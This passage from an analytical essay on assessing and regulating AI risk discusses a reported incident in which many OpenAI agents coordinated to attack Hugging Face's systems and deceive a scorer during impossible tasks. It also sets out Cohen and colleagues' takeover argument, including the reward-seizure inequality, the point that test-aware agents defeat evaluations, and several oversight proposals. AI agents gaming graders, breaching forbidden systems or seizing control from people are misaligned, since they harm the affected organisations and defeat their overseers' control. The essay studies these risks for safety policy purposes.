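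Capability explains why such an attack was possible. Less capable agents might have tried the same things and failed, just as OpenAI's earlier models failed to publish on GitHub. But an agent that can break into a company's systems can also leave them alone, so capability doesn't explain why these agents attacked. Their instructions explain why they tried to complete their tasks, but not why they used methods that the instructions ruled out, especially after recognising that those methods were out of bounds.

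Goal pursuit explains more of the detail than a learned routine of attacking whatever system was within reach. The agent that coordinated much of the work on deceiving the scorer asked others to find out whether Hugging Face's systems were connected to the test. After they found no connection, it seemed to lose interest in the attack. A learned routine wouldn't predict this. If the agent wanted to pass its impossible task, it had a reason to drop an attack that wouldn't help it do so.

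Deflationists can accept this explanation and still deny that the agents were conscious, understood anything or had purposes of their own. They can also point out that the aim of passing came from the task. But they would need another reason to deny that the agents had goals in the undemanding sense. It is a separate question whether the agents would have stopped if someone had cancelled their tasks.

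### How far the alarming results extend

These results apply most directly to the systems and conditions that produced them. Most of the agents in the attack used a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and OpenAI had switched off some of GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards for the test. Many of the agents had impossible tasks, and some could work on them for days. OpenAI launched at least tens of thousands of agents in these experiments, and 1,200 of them used the message board. That is 6% if there were 20,000 agents, and less if there were more.

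But of the 533 agents active on the board while the attack was growing, more than 90% soon took part. So access to the board may have mattered a great deal, and the same agents might have behaved differently if OpenAI had managed to keep them apart. Neither 6% nor 90% is a good estimate for a company that runs one coding agent on tasks that can be done.

Anyone who doubts that the falling rates in OLMo-3 apply to long-running agents should be just as reluctant to apply the Hugging Face results to every model trained by reinforcement learning. Still, one serious incident is enough to refute the claim that no language agent would do such a thing, while showing that all of them are safe would take more than one well-behaved model.

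The cause of the behaviour is still unclear. Wijk and colleagues had agreed not to investigate how it arose during training, so their findings can't show whether it came from long-horizon reinforcement learning, training in collaboration, the impossible tasks, or a combination of these. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations to examine whether misbehaviour can be traced to specific reinforcement learning runs. Investigators could test this by giving the same impossible tasks to copies of the model saved before and after each run. If the copy from before a run reported that its task was impossible, and the copy from after that run looked for ways to cheat, the run would be the likely cause, provided that both copies were skilled enough to cheat.

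## Assessing risk by training and deployment

Comparing a model before and after a training run takes time, but a company that wants to deploy an agent next week has to judge the agent's risk now. It can judge that kind of system by how developers trained it and what it will have access to, or it can rely on a general view about AI.

A general view of AI risk can be right on average and still mislead about particular deployments. Suppose that of 1,000 deployments, 990 are chat assistants with a 0.01% chance each of causing serious harm in a year, and 10 are long-running agents with a 5% chance each. The average is about 0.06%, which is six times the risk for an assistant and less than one-eightieth of the risk for an agent. Debating whether 0.06% is the right figure for "AI" would not help anyone find the deployments to worry about.

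Assessing risk therefore requires grouping systems by features that affect whether they will pursue an outcome against people's wishes and whether they could succeed. Several researchers have proposed such groupings, but they disagree about which features matter most.

### A ban based on long-term planning

The most restrictive of these proposals comes from *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, an article in *Science* by Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024). It concerns reinforcement-learning agents that plan over long periods far more effectively than humans. Cohen and colleagues argue that if developers give such a system the objective of maximising its reward and at some point withhold the reward, it has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop if it gets the opportunity.

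Michael Cohen explained the assumptions behind this in an interview with the Center for AI Policy. The agent can form hypotheses about the world at least as well as people can, and it gathers information whenever doing so is worthwhile. It does not rule out in advance that interfering with the delivery of its reward would bring a high reward, and it can experiment with this without giving up much. If the agent could also take control of human infrastructure, Cohen concludes that a sufficiently advanced one probably would, and would then set its own reward to the maximum. Its main incentive would then be to make interruptions less likely. It could always reduce the chance of an interruption further by using more energy, so Cohen expects human extinction as a side effect.

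The incentive depends on how far ahead the system looks. Suppose it expects an average reward of r per step if it leaves people in charge. Seizing control would take c steps without reward and succeed with probability s. Success would bring a reward of 1 on every later step, and failure would bring nothing. Over T steps, seizing control has the higher expected reward if

s(T − c) > rT

With r = 0.9, c = 50 and T = 1,000, trying to seize control would raise the system's expected reward only if its chance of success were above about 95%. If it expects people to withhold half of its reward, so that r = 0.5, a chance above 53% is enough. But if T is 50 or less, seizing control never raises its expected reward, because the episode ends before any reward from doing so arrives.

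Cohen designed an agent called Boxed Myopic AI around this last case. The agent works with a person in a sealed room and maximises only the reward from the current episode. The person has to end the episode before the door will open, so nothing the agent does to the outside world can affect that reward. *The loss of control of AI* (Cohen 2026), the abstract of a talk, lists imitating humans and pessimism as two other remedies. Pessimism means judging each action by the worst outcome among the plausible hypotheses. Cohen thinks all three remedies unavoidably make a system less capable, so companies would need international coordination to avoid a race to the bottom.

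Cohen and colleagues extend the argument beyond reward to "long-term planning agents", which are algorithms designed to produce plans and to prefer those they expect to better serve a given goal over a long period. Cohen accepts that some such agents would be harmless or even wonderful, but he objects that nobody knows how to build those while avoiding the harmful ones.

They also think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger in sufficiently capable agents. Giving an agent a real opportunity to escape human control is dangerous because the agent may take it. A fake opportunity works as a test only if the agent is fooled, since an agent that recognises the test has a reason to behave well until deployment. Cohen warns that years of research could show that a technique works on every existing agent and still be irrelevant to the first agent that sees through it.

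Suppose evaluators think there is a 20% chance that a model would try to escape, and their test catches 80% of the models that would. If the model passes, the chance falls to 0.2 × 0.2 / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8), or about 5%. But if a dangerous model recognises 95% of such tests and always passes those, it passes 96% of the time, and the chance falls only to about 19%. In either case, a failed test would still be strong evidence of danger. Tests can reveal a lot about present systems, as one did when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during it, but they are better at raising an estimate of risk than at lowering it.

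Because they don't trust tests, Cohen and colleagues propose that governments forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents and strictly control the resources needed to build them. They also propose mandatory reporting and production controls. According to a passage quoted in *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025), they would count a system as dangerously capable if its developers used enough resources that it might have dangerous capabilities. In the interview, Cohen suggested that regulators list those capabilities and estimate the computing power and training regime each would require. He called computing power a crude measure and was unsure whether the threshold should be 10 to the "20 something" or the "30 something" operations.

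Cohen would exempt systems that purely imitate humans, however capable they are, because he doesn't expect them to use their abilities for radically superhuman ends. This exemption turns a deflationary verdict into a rule. It is based on the idea that the system has learned only to do what people do, so it should lapse once developers add reinforcement learning. Cohen thinks it plausible that retraining an imitator towards another objective could release abilities that imitation had left unused. In 2024, he described chatbots as technically reinforcement learners, "just not very strong ones", whose strength came from human text. Regulators could not assume the same of an agent built two years later.

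The exemption for imitation also needs careful limits, because a model can be trained to copy the outputs of a reinforcement-learning agent instead of a human's. If the rule exempted all imitation, a developer could train a prohibited agent abroad and legally copy it at home.

### Whether the argument requires a system to seek reward

Alex Turner's objection applies directly to the first part of the argument, which is about systems that try to maximise reward. He argues that training may leave a system pursuing whatever was associated with reward, such as putting rubbish in bins, rather than reward itself. Cohen replies that reinforcement-learning algorithms are meant to make an agent choose actions that maximise reward, and that agents which are open-minded about what brings reward will do better in complicated environments.

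This answer is convincing only in environments where that open-mindedness makes a difference during training. If putting rubbish in bins always earned the reward, an agent that cared only about bins would have scored as well as one that cared about reward. But if the developers kept changing how they scored the work, an agent that investigated the scoring would have had an advantage.

The Future of Life Institute's short profile *Michael Cohen* gives a more general version of his argument, in which an advanced agent is likely to interfere with any physical system meant to produce observations that the agent treats as information about its goal. A reward signal is one example, and a user's messages about what counts as success could be another. But the argument still applies only to an agent that treats such signals as more than advice.

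The argument about long-term planning agents can apply even if the agent doesn't care about reward or feedback. Suppose a coding agent has come to pursue a state in which all the tests pass. It has no reason to seize control of its reward, but it has a reason to stop anyone from adding a test that would fail. The argument applies only if the agent has a goal that people might interfere with and no equally strong tendency to accept their interference. An agent that had learned to repair a program and to stop whenever the user said so would gain nothing by avoiding shutdown.

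Which safeguards would work depends on which version is right. If an agent pursues reward, its developers should above all protect the scoring system. If it aims to finish tasks, protecting the scoring system will do little, and they would do better to limit its access and train it on tasks that users cancel halfway through.

Cohen and colleagues don't have to settle this, because they define long-term planning agents by their design. A regulator can look up what objective a developer used without knowing what the system learned from it. But design is an imperfect guide to the result. Some agents designed to plan for the long term may learn only routines, and software can prompt a model that nobody designed as a planner for a long plan, then carry it out.

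### What different rules measure

Most rules for AI systems measure only one part of the risk. Let k be the number of times during a task that some limit blocks an agent, u the chance that it tries to get round the limit each time, and q the chance that an attempt succeeds and does serious harm. If these events are independent, the chance of serious harm during the task is

1 − (1 − uq)^k

Deployment strongly affects k, since an agent that works alone for days will run into more limits than one that answers a question. Training affects u. The agent's capability and the safeguards around it determine q.

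Thresholds for training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used in training, estimate capability indirectly. Osogami explains that under the EU AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to have high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 operations. Its provider then has extra obligations, such as supplying technical documentation. A common estimate of training compute is 6ND, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of training tokens. For Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, this gives about 3.6 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold.

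Developers can estimate training compute before they start training, but the estimate doesn't depend on how the model is used. Llama 3.1 would have the same figure whether it answered homework questions or ran a company's servers on its own. If developers spent a further 10% of the compute on long-horizon RL, the figure would rise by only 10%, although that training might be what makes the model persistent.

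Osogami adds that much of an agent's reasoning ability can come from computation done while it runs. He doesn't think regulators can solve this by counting that computation too. Many people may run copies of one agent in parallel, and one run may use results that an earlier run stored. If an agent keeps learning, there is no clear line between running it and training it.

Some rules measure capability more directly. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires the company to sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold. At a "Critical" threshold, it also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release the model. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) called on OpenAI's behalf for mandatory national safety requirements, also based on capability.

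But a model's capability differs from its tendency to use it. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) criticises earlier work for equating goal-directedness with success at tasks, and proposes measuring instead how readily a model uses the capabilities it has. Suppose two agents would each succeed in 30% of their attempts to get round a limit, and so get the same score on a capability test. The first makes an attempt once in every 1,000 times that a limit blocks it, and the second once in every 20. The chance of harm each time a limit blocks them is then 0.03% for the first and 1.5% for the second.

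In late September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed a rule that depends on the kind of training: developers should need structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement-learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, which *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. OpenAI describes such cases as an aspiration and concedes that making them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power will be difficult.

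A rule of this kind applies while an agent's tendencies may be changing, a stage that a test just before release would miss. It also covers models a company never means to release, such as the one that most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which sets out how the company meets EU and Californian requirements, applies to models the company has deployed externally, but only in some cases to those it uses internally.

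OpenAI already combines several features to decide which activities to monitor. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), the company monitors all reinforcement-learning training and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds 20% to the computing cost of whatever it covers, which is a reason to apply it only to some kinds of system.

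OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) also describes a safety review when a model moves from research to internal use and another when it moves from internal use to release. During research, the company relies more on isolation and monitoring because it is less sure how the model will behave, and it trains frontier models without live internet access. These distinctions are sensible, but OpenAI both sets the standards and judges whether it has met them.

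### Rules based on autonomy or agency

Osogami would limit how many actions an agent can take without human intervention, and an agent that reached its limit would have to consult a person. His simplest rule lets an agent take T actions in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T − 1 actions carry very low risk. Developers would give a regulator a list of the actions available to the agent, the longest sequence it may take by itself, and evidence that shorter sequences are safe. They could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as calls to other software, and ignore the tokens the model writes while reasoning.

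An advantage of this rule is that evaluators can apply it without knowing how the agent works or whether it has goals. But the number of actions depends heavily on how one counts. A coding agent can write a script that deletes 10,000 files and run it with a single command. The evidence would also be hard to collect. To be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 10,000 sequences of a certain length lead to disaster, evaluators would need about 30,000 sequences without a disaster (3 divided by 0.0001). Osogami himself points out that an agent might behave harmlessly until a chosen date, so a long record of safe sequences would show little in that case.

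He handles cooperating agents by counting their combined actions. He has no solution yet for agents that collaborate by chance. The agents in the July attack worked together even though OpenAI meant to isolate them, and a limit on each agent's actions would not have limited what 700 of them could do together.

Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, instead propose measuring a system's tendencies from its internal activations. They divide agency into preference rigidity (how consistently a system keeps its preferences across tasks), independent operation (how far it proceeds without asking for guidance), and goal persistence (how far it keeps pursuing a goal despite obstacles). They would train probes to measure each property. Software would then adjust the property by replacing the activations h with h + αd, where d is the direction the probe found and α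 sets the strength of the change.

If this worked, regulators could require tests, set lower limits for sensitive uses and impose an absolute ceiling. Insurers could charge more for agents with more agency. Boddy and Joseph also expect internal measurements to be harder for a deceptive model to manipulate than its answers. That would partly meet Cohen's objection to testing.

They acknowledge that their method still needs empirical validation. A probe might find the model's representation of a persistent character in a story instead of the model's own persistence, and changing that representation might not affect the model's behavior. Arghal and colleagues altered the activations from which they had read a model's map of a grid, but its moves stayed the same. A test of the method on persistence would have to show that reducing persistence makes an agent more likely to give up when it meets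 an obstacle, without making it worse at tasks that have no obstacles.

The best setting isn't obvious either. For critical infrastructure, Boddy and Joseph suggest low preference rigidity and low independence but high goal persistence, for reliability. An agent that runs part of a power grid should keep working after a sensor fails. But OpenAI's persistent model treated its security restrictions as another obstacle, and an agent in a power station might treat safety limits the same way. Persistence probably needs to be measured separately for obstacles that people want the agent to overcome and for those they have put there deliberately.

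Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, profile a system by its autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality instead of giving it a single score. The profile doesn't assume that the system has human-like mental states, so a deflationist can use it without changing their view. They compare AlphaGo, which plays only Go, with Waymo's self-driving cars, ChatGPT-3.5 without tools, and Claude 3.5 with tools. The last two are both language models, but they differ in what they can do without a person directing each step.

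Profiles help people tell different kinds of systems apart and match oversight to each. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel adapt their scale of autonomy from the levels used for self-driving cars, and warn that without such levels, regulators may apply identical standards to very different agents. But a profile leaves out how developers trained the system. Two agents could have equal autonomy and equally complex goals even though one gives up a task when its user cancels it and the other doesn't.

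One objection to any such classification is that it dates quickly, and both language models Kasirzadeh and Gabriel chose were well behind the frontier by late 2026. Their dimensions have lasted better, because a regulator can place a new agent on the same scales. A requirement to reassess any system that gains new tools also still applies to products nobody had thought of, whereas a list of approved products would have been useless within a year or two.

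### An argument that language agents are safer

Classifying AI systems by kind can also lower an estimate of their risk. In a 2023 essay, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that the rise of language agents had made a catastrophe from losing control of AI much less likely. They thought language agents avoided three problems that traditional reinforcement-learning agents have.

The first problem is that developers of a traditional system have to express a goal as a mathematical reward, and they often get it wrong. Researchers who wanted a robot to stack red Lego bricks on blue ones rewarded it for the height of the red brick's underside, and it learned to turn the brick upside down. A language agent's user can just write "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model will interpret this correctly. The second problem is learning the wrong goal, as when the system in Langosco's video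 game learned to pursue collecting keys as a goal in addition to opening chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini expected a language agent to understand that keys are only a means. The third problem is that neural networks are hard to interpret, but a language agent stores its goals and plans as sentences that people can read.

They then revised an estimate by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, assuming that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI). Each probability is conditional on the earlier statements being true.

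| Statement | Carlsmith | Large reductions | Modest reductions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that don't seek power are much harder to build | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| Some systems meet inputs that make them seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| This grows until humanity permanently loses power | 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| The loss is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

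Their figures reflect both how safe they thought language agents were and how likely they thought people were to use them instead of other designs. They offered the numbers as an illustration, but the form of the argument is sound. If an architecture removes some of the reasons for expecting harm, systems that use it should get a lower risk estimate. As with a deflationary verdict, the conclusion then depends on whether its grounds still hold for later systems.

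Reinforcement learning weakens several of them. A user still gives the agent its task in ordinary language, but developers have also trained it with a reward, and they can get that reward wrong as easily as the researchers did with the Lego bricks. GPT-OSS-20B also picked up a useless key in 17% of Arghal and colleagues' runs with no door, which is some evidence against the point about keys.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini considered the worry that the underlying model might secretly promote goals of its own. They replied that the model gets no information that its outputs control an agent, so it would have no basis for steering that agent. This is no longer true once developers train the model inside the software loop, where it receives the result of every command it writes. They also argued that a model with fixed weights could pursue a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory,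 where people could read it. This argument fails if the weights keep changing. Even with fixed weights, a tendency learned before release is already in the weights, so the model doesn't need to store it in the agent's memory.

Software can still save an agent's plans in readable form, and the persistent model at OpenAI described its workarounds openly. But rewarding an agent for results doesn't require its saved plans to match what it does. OpenAI now tests during training how reliably monitors can detect unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions, which suggests that the company doesn't take reliable detection for granted.

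Suppose reinforcement learning undid the reductions for the first two statements, but readable plans preserved the reduction for the third. With the large reduction, the result would be 0.4 × 0.65 × 0.04 × 0.95, or about 1%. With the modest reduction, it would be about 5%. Both are below Carlsmith's 10%, but the first is about 20 times Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's corresponding figure, and the second is nearly 3 times theirs.

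They foresaw this possibility. They warned that language agents might do worse than reinforcement-learning agents at tasks that require experimentation, and that this would encourage investment in reinforcement learning. They suggested confining it to separate modules for narrow tasks. Developers who instead used it to train the whole model on long tasks built a different kind of agent, which the 2023 estimate doesn't cover. The estimate may still be about right for an agent made by adding notes and a loop to a model without such training.

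### One base model in three systems

To illustrate how an assessment might proceed, suppose developers pretrain one base model and use it in three ways. First, they train it on human preferences for single replies and release it as a chat assistant without tools or lasting memory. Second, without changing the assistant's weights, they give it a command line and a file for notes, and let it work alone for eight hours debugging a large program that keeps crashing. Third, they train it with long-horizon RL on thousands of such tasks and, after release, continue to update its weights from its work.

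The table leaves out the grounds that hold for all three but don't bear on behaviour, such as not being alive.

| System | Grounds left for denying goals | Tests to repeat | Changes that require reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat assistant | Nobody has rewarded it for the results of long sequences of actions; it mostly reacts to prompts; it keeps nothing between sessions | Flattery and harmful advice, including in long conversations | Any tool, lasting notes or further training |
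| Same weights with tools and notes for eight hours | Nobody has rewarded it for the results of long sequences of actions | Blocked routes, cancelled tasks, and notes that evaluators reword or delete | New tools or permissions, longer runs, contact with other agents, or a different model |
| After long-horizon RL, with continuing updates | None based on its training or memory; only failures in new tests | All of the tests above, before and after the RL, plus impossible tasks, changed graders and apparently unmonitored runs | Every RL run or substantial update, and any sign that it recognises tests |

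For the chat assistant, the old denials are still fairly informative. "It only predicts text" is already false, because developers have trained the assistant on preferences, but it has had little opportunity to learn that an action can be rewarded many steps later. It can flatter a user into a bad decision, but it can't bypass a restriction on a server, because it has no access to one, so k is 0 in the earlier formula.

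Giving a chat assistant tools and notes changes what it can do, but not what the underlying model has learned. Suppose that limits block the model 20 times during an eight-hour task, that it tries to get round one in every 1,000 of these blocks, and that 10% of its attempts succeed and do serious harm. The chance of serious harm is then 1 − (1 − 0.001 × 0.1)^20, or about 0.2% per task. The developers have to measure how often the model tries to get round limits with the tools connected, because the chat assistant had no limits of this kind.

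After long-horizon RL, the developers might find that the agent tries to get round one limit in every 20. With everything else unchanged, the chance of serious harm rises to about 9.5% per task. If training has also made the agent better at such attempts, so that 30% succeed, the chance is about 26%. These numbers are invented, and a real RL run might leave u unchanged or lower it. The results for OLMo-3 would suggest a decrease, if its falling rate of instrumental answers is real. Testing the agent before and after training is meant to show whether u rises, falls or stays the same.

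Measured behaviour is a better guide to u than training history when the tests resemble deployment. If an agent met 6,000 limits in realistic tests and never tried to get round one, the developers could be 95% confident that u was below about 0.05% in such conditions (3 divided by 6,000), however they had trained it. But training history helps them decide which conditions to test. If they rewarded the agent only for finishing tasks, they need to test it on tasks it can't finish. If they always monitored it during training, they need to test it when it believes that nobody is watching. Training history also matters more as models get better at recognising tests, because a good result is then weaker evidence of how they will behave in deployment.

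Developers disclose little about training, so people outside the company usually don't know a system's history. A customer might know that an agent works for eight hours but not whether it has had long-horizon RL. If the customer thinks the two are equally likely and uses the figures of 0.2% and 9.5%, the estimate is about 4.9%, much higher than most people would expect from a lack of information. A regulator could reasonably use the higher figure until the developer supplied evidence for the lower one, which would also give developers a reason to disclose more.

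Some systems will fall between the three. For example, developers might train the assistant with RLVR on short mathematics problems, or train it to imitate transcripts from the third system. An assessor doesn't have to decide which category such a model belongs to. Short problems give the model practice at working towards a checked result but little at getting past obstacles in a computer system, so the blocked-route tests matter more than its category. Training on the transcripts may pass on the third system's habits without any RL, so the assessor should run all of that system's tests.

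Continuing updates are the hardest to handle. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports that OpenAI has to revise its safety reports if later training changes a model's capabilities or if new integrations increase risk, and that it commits under EU rules to consider updating them at least every six months. A model whose weights changed daily would go through about 180 versions in that time. Developers could run a short set of tests on every version and the full set whenever the results changed noticeably. They would also have to compare each version with the last fully assessed one, because small daily changes that each look harmless could add up to a different agent.
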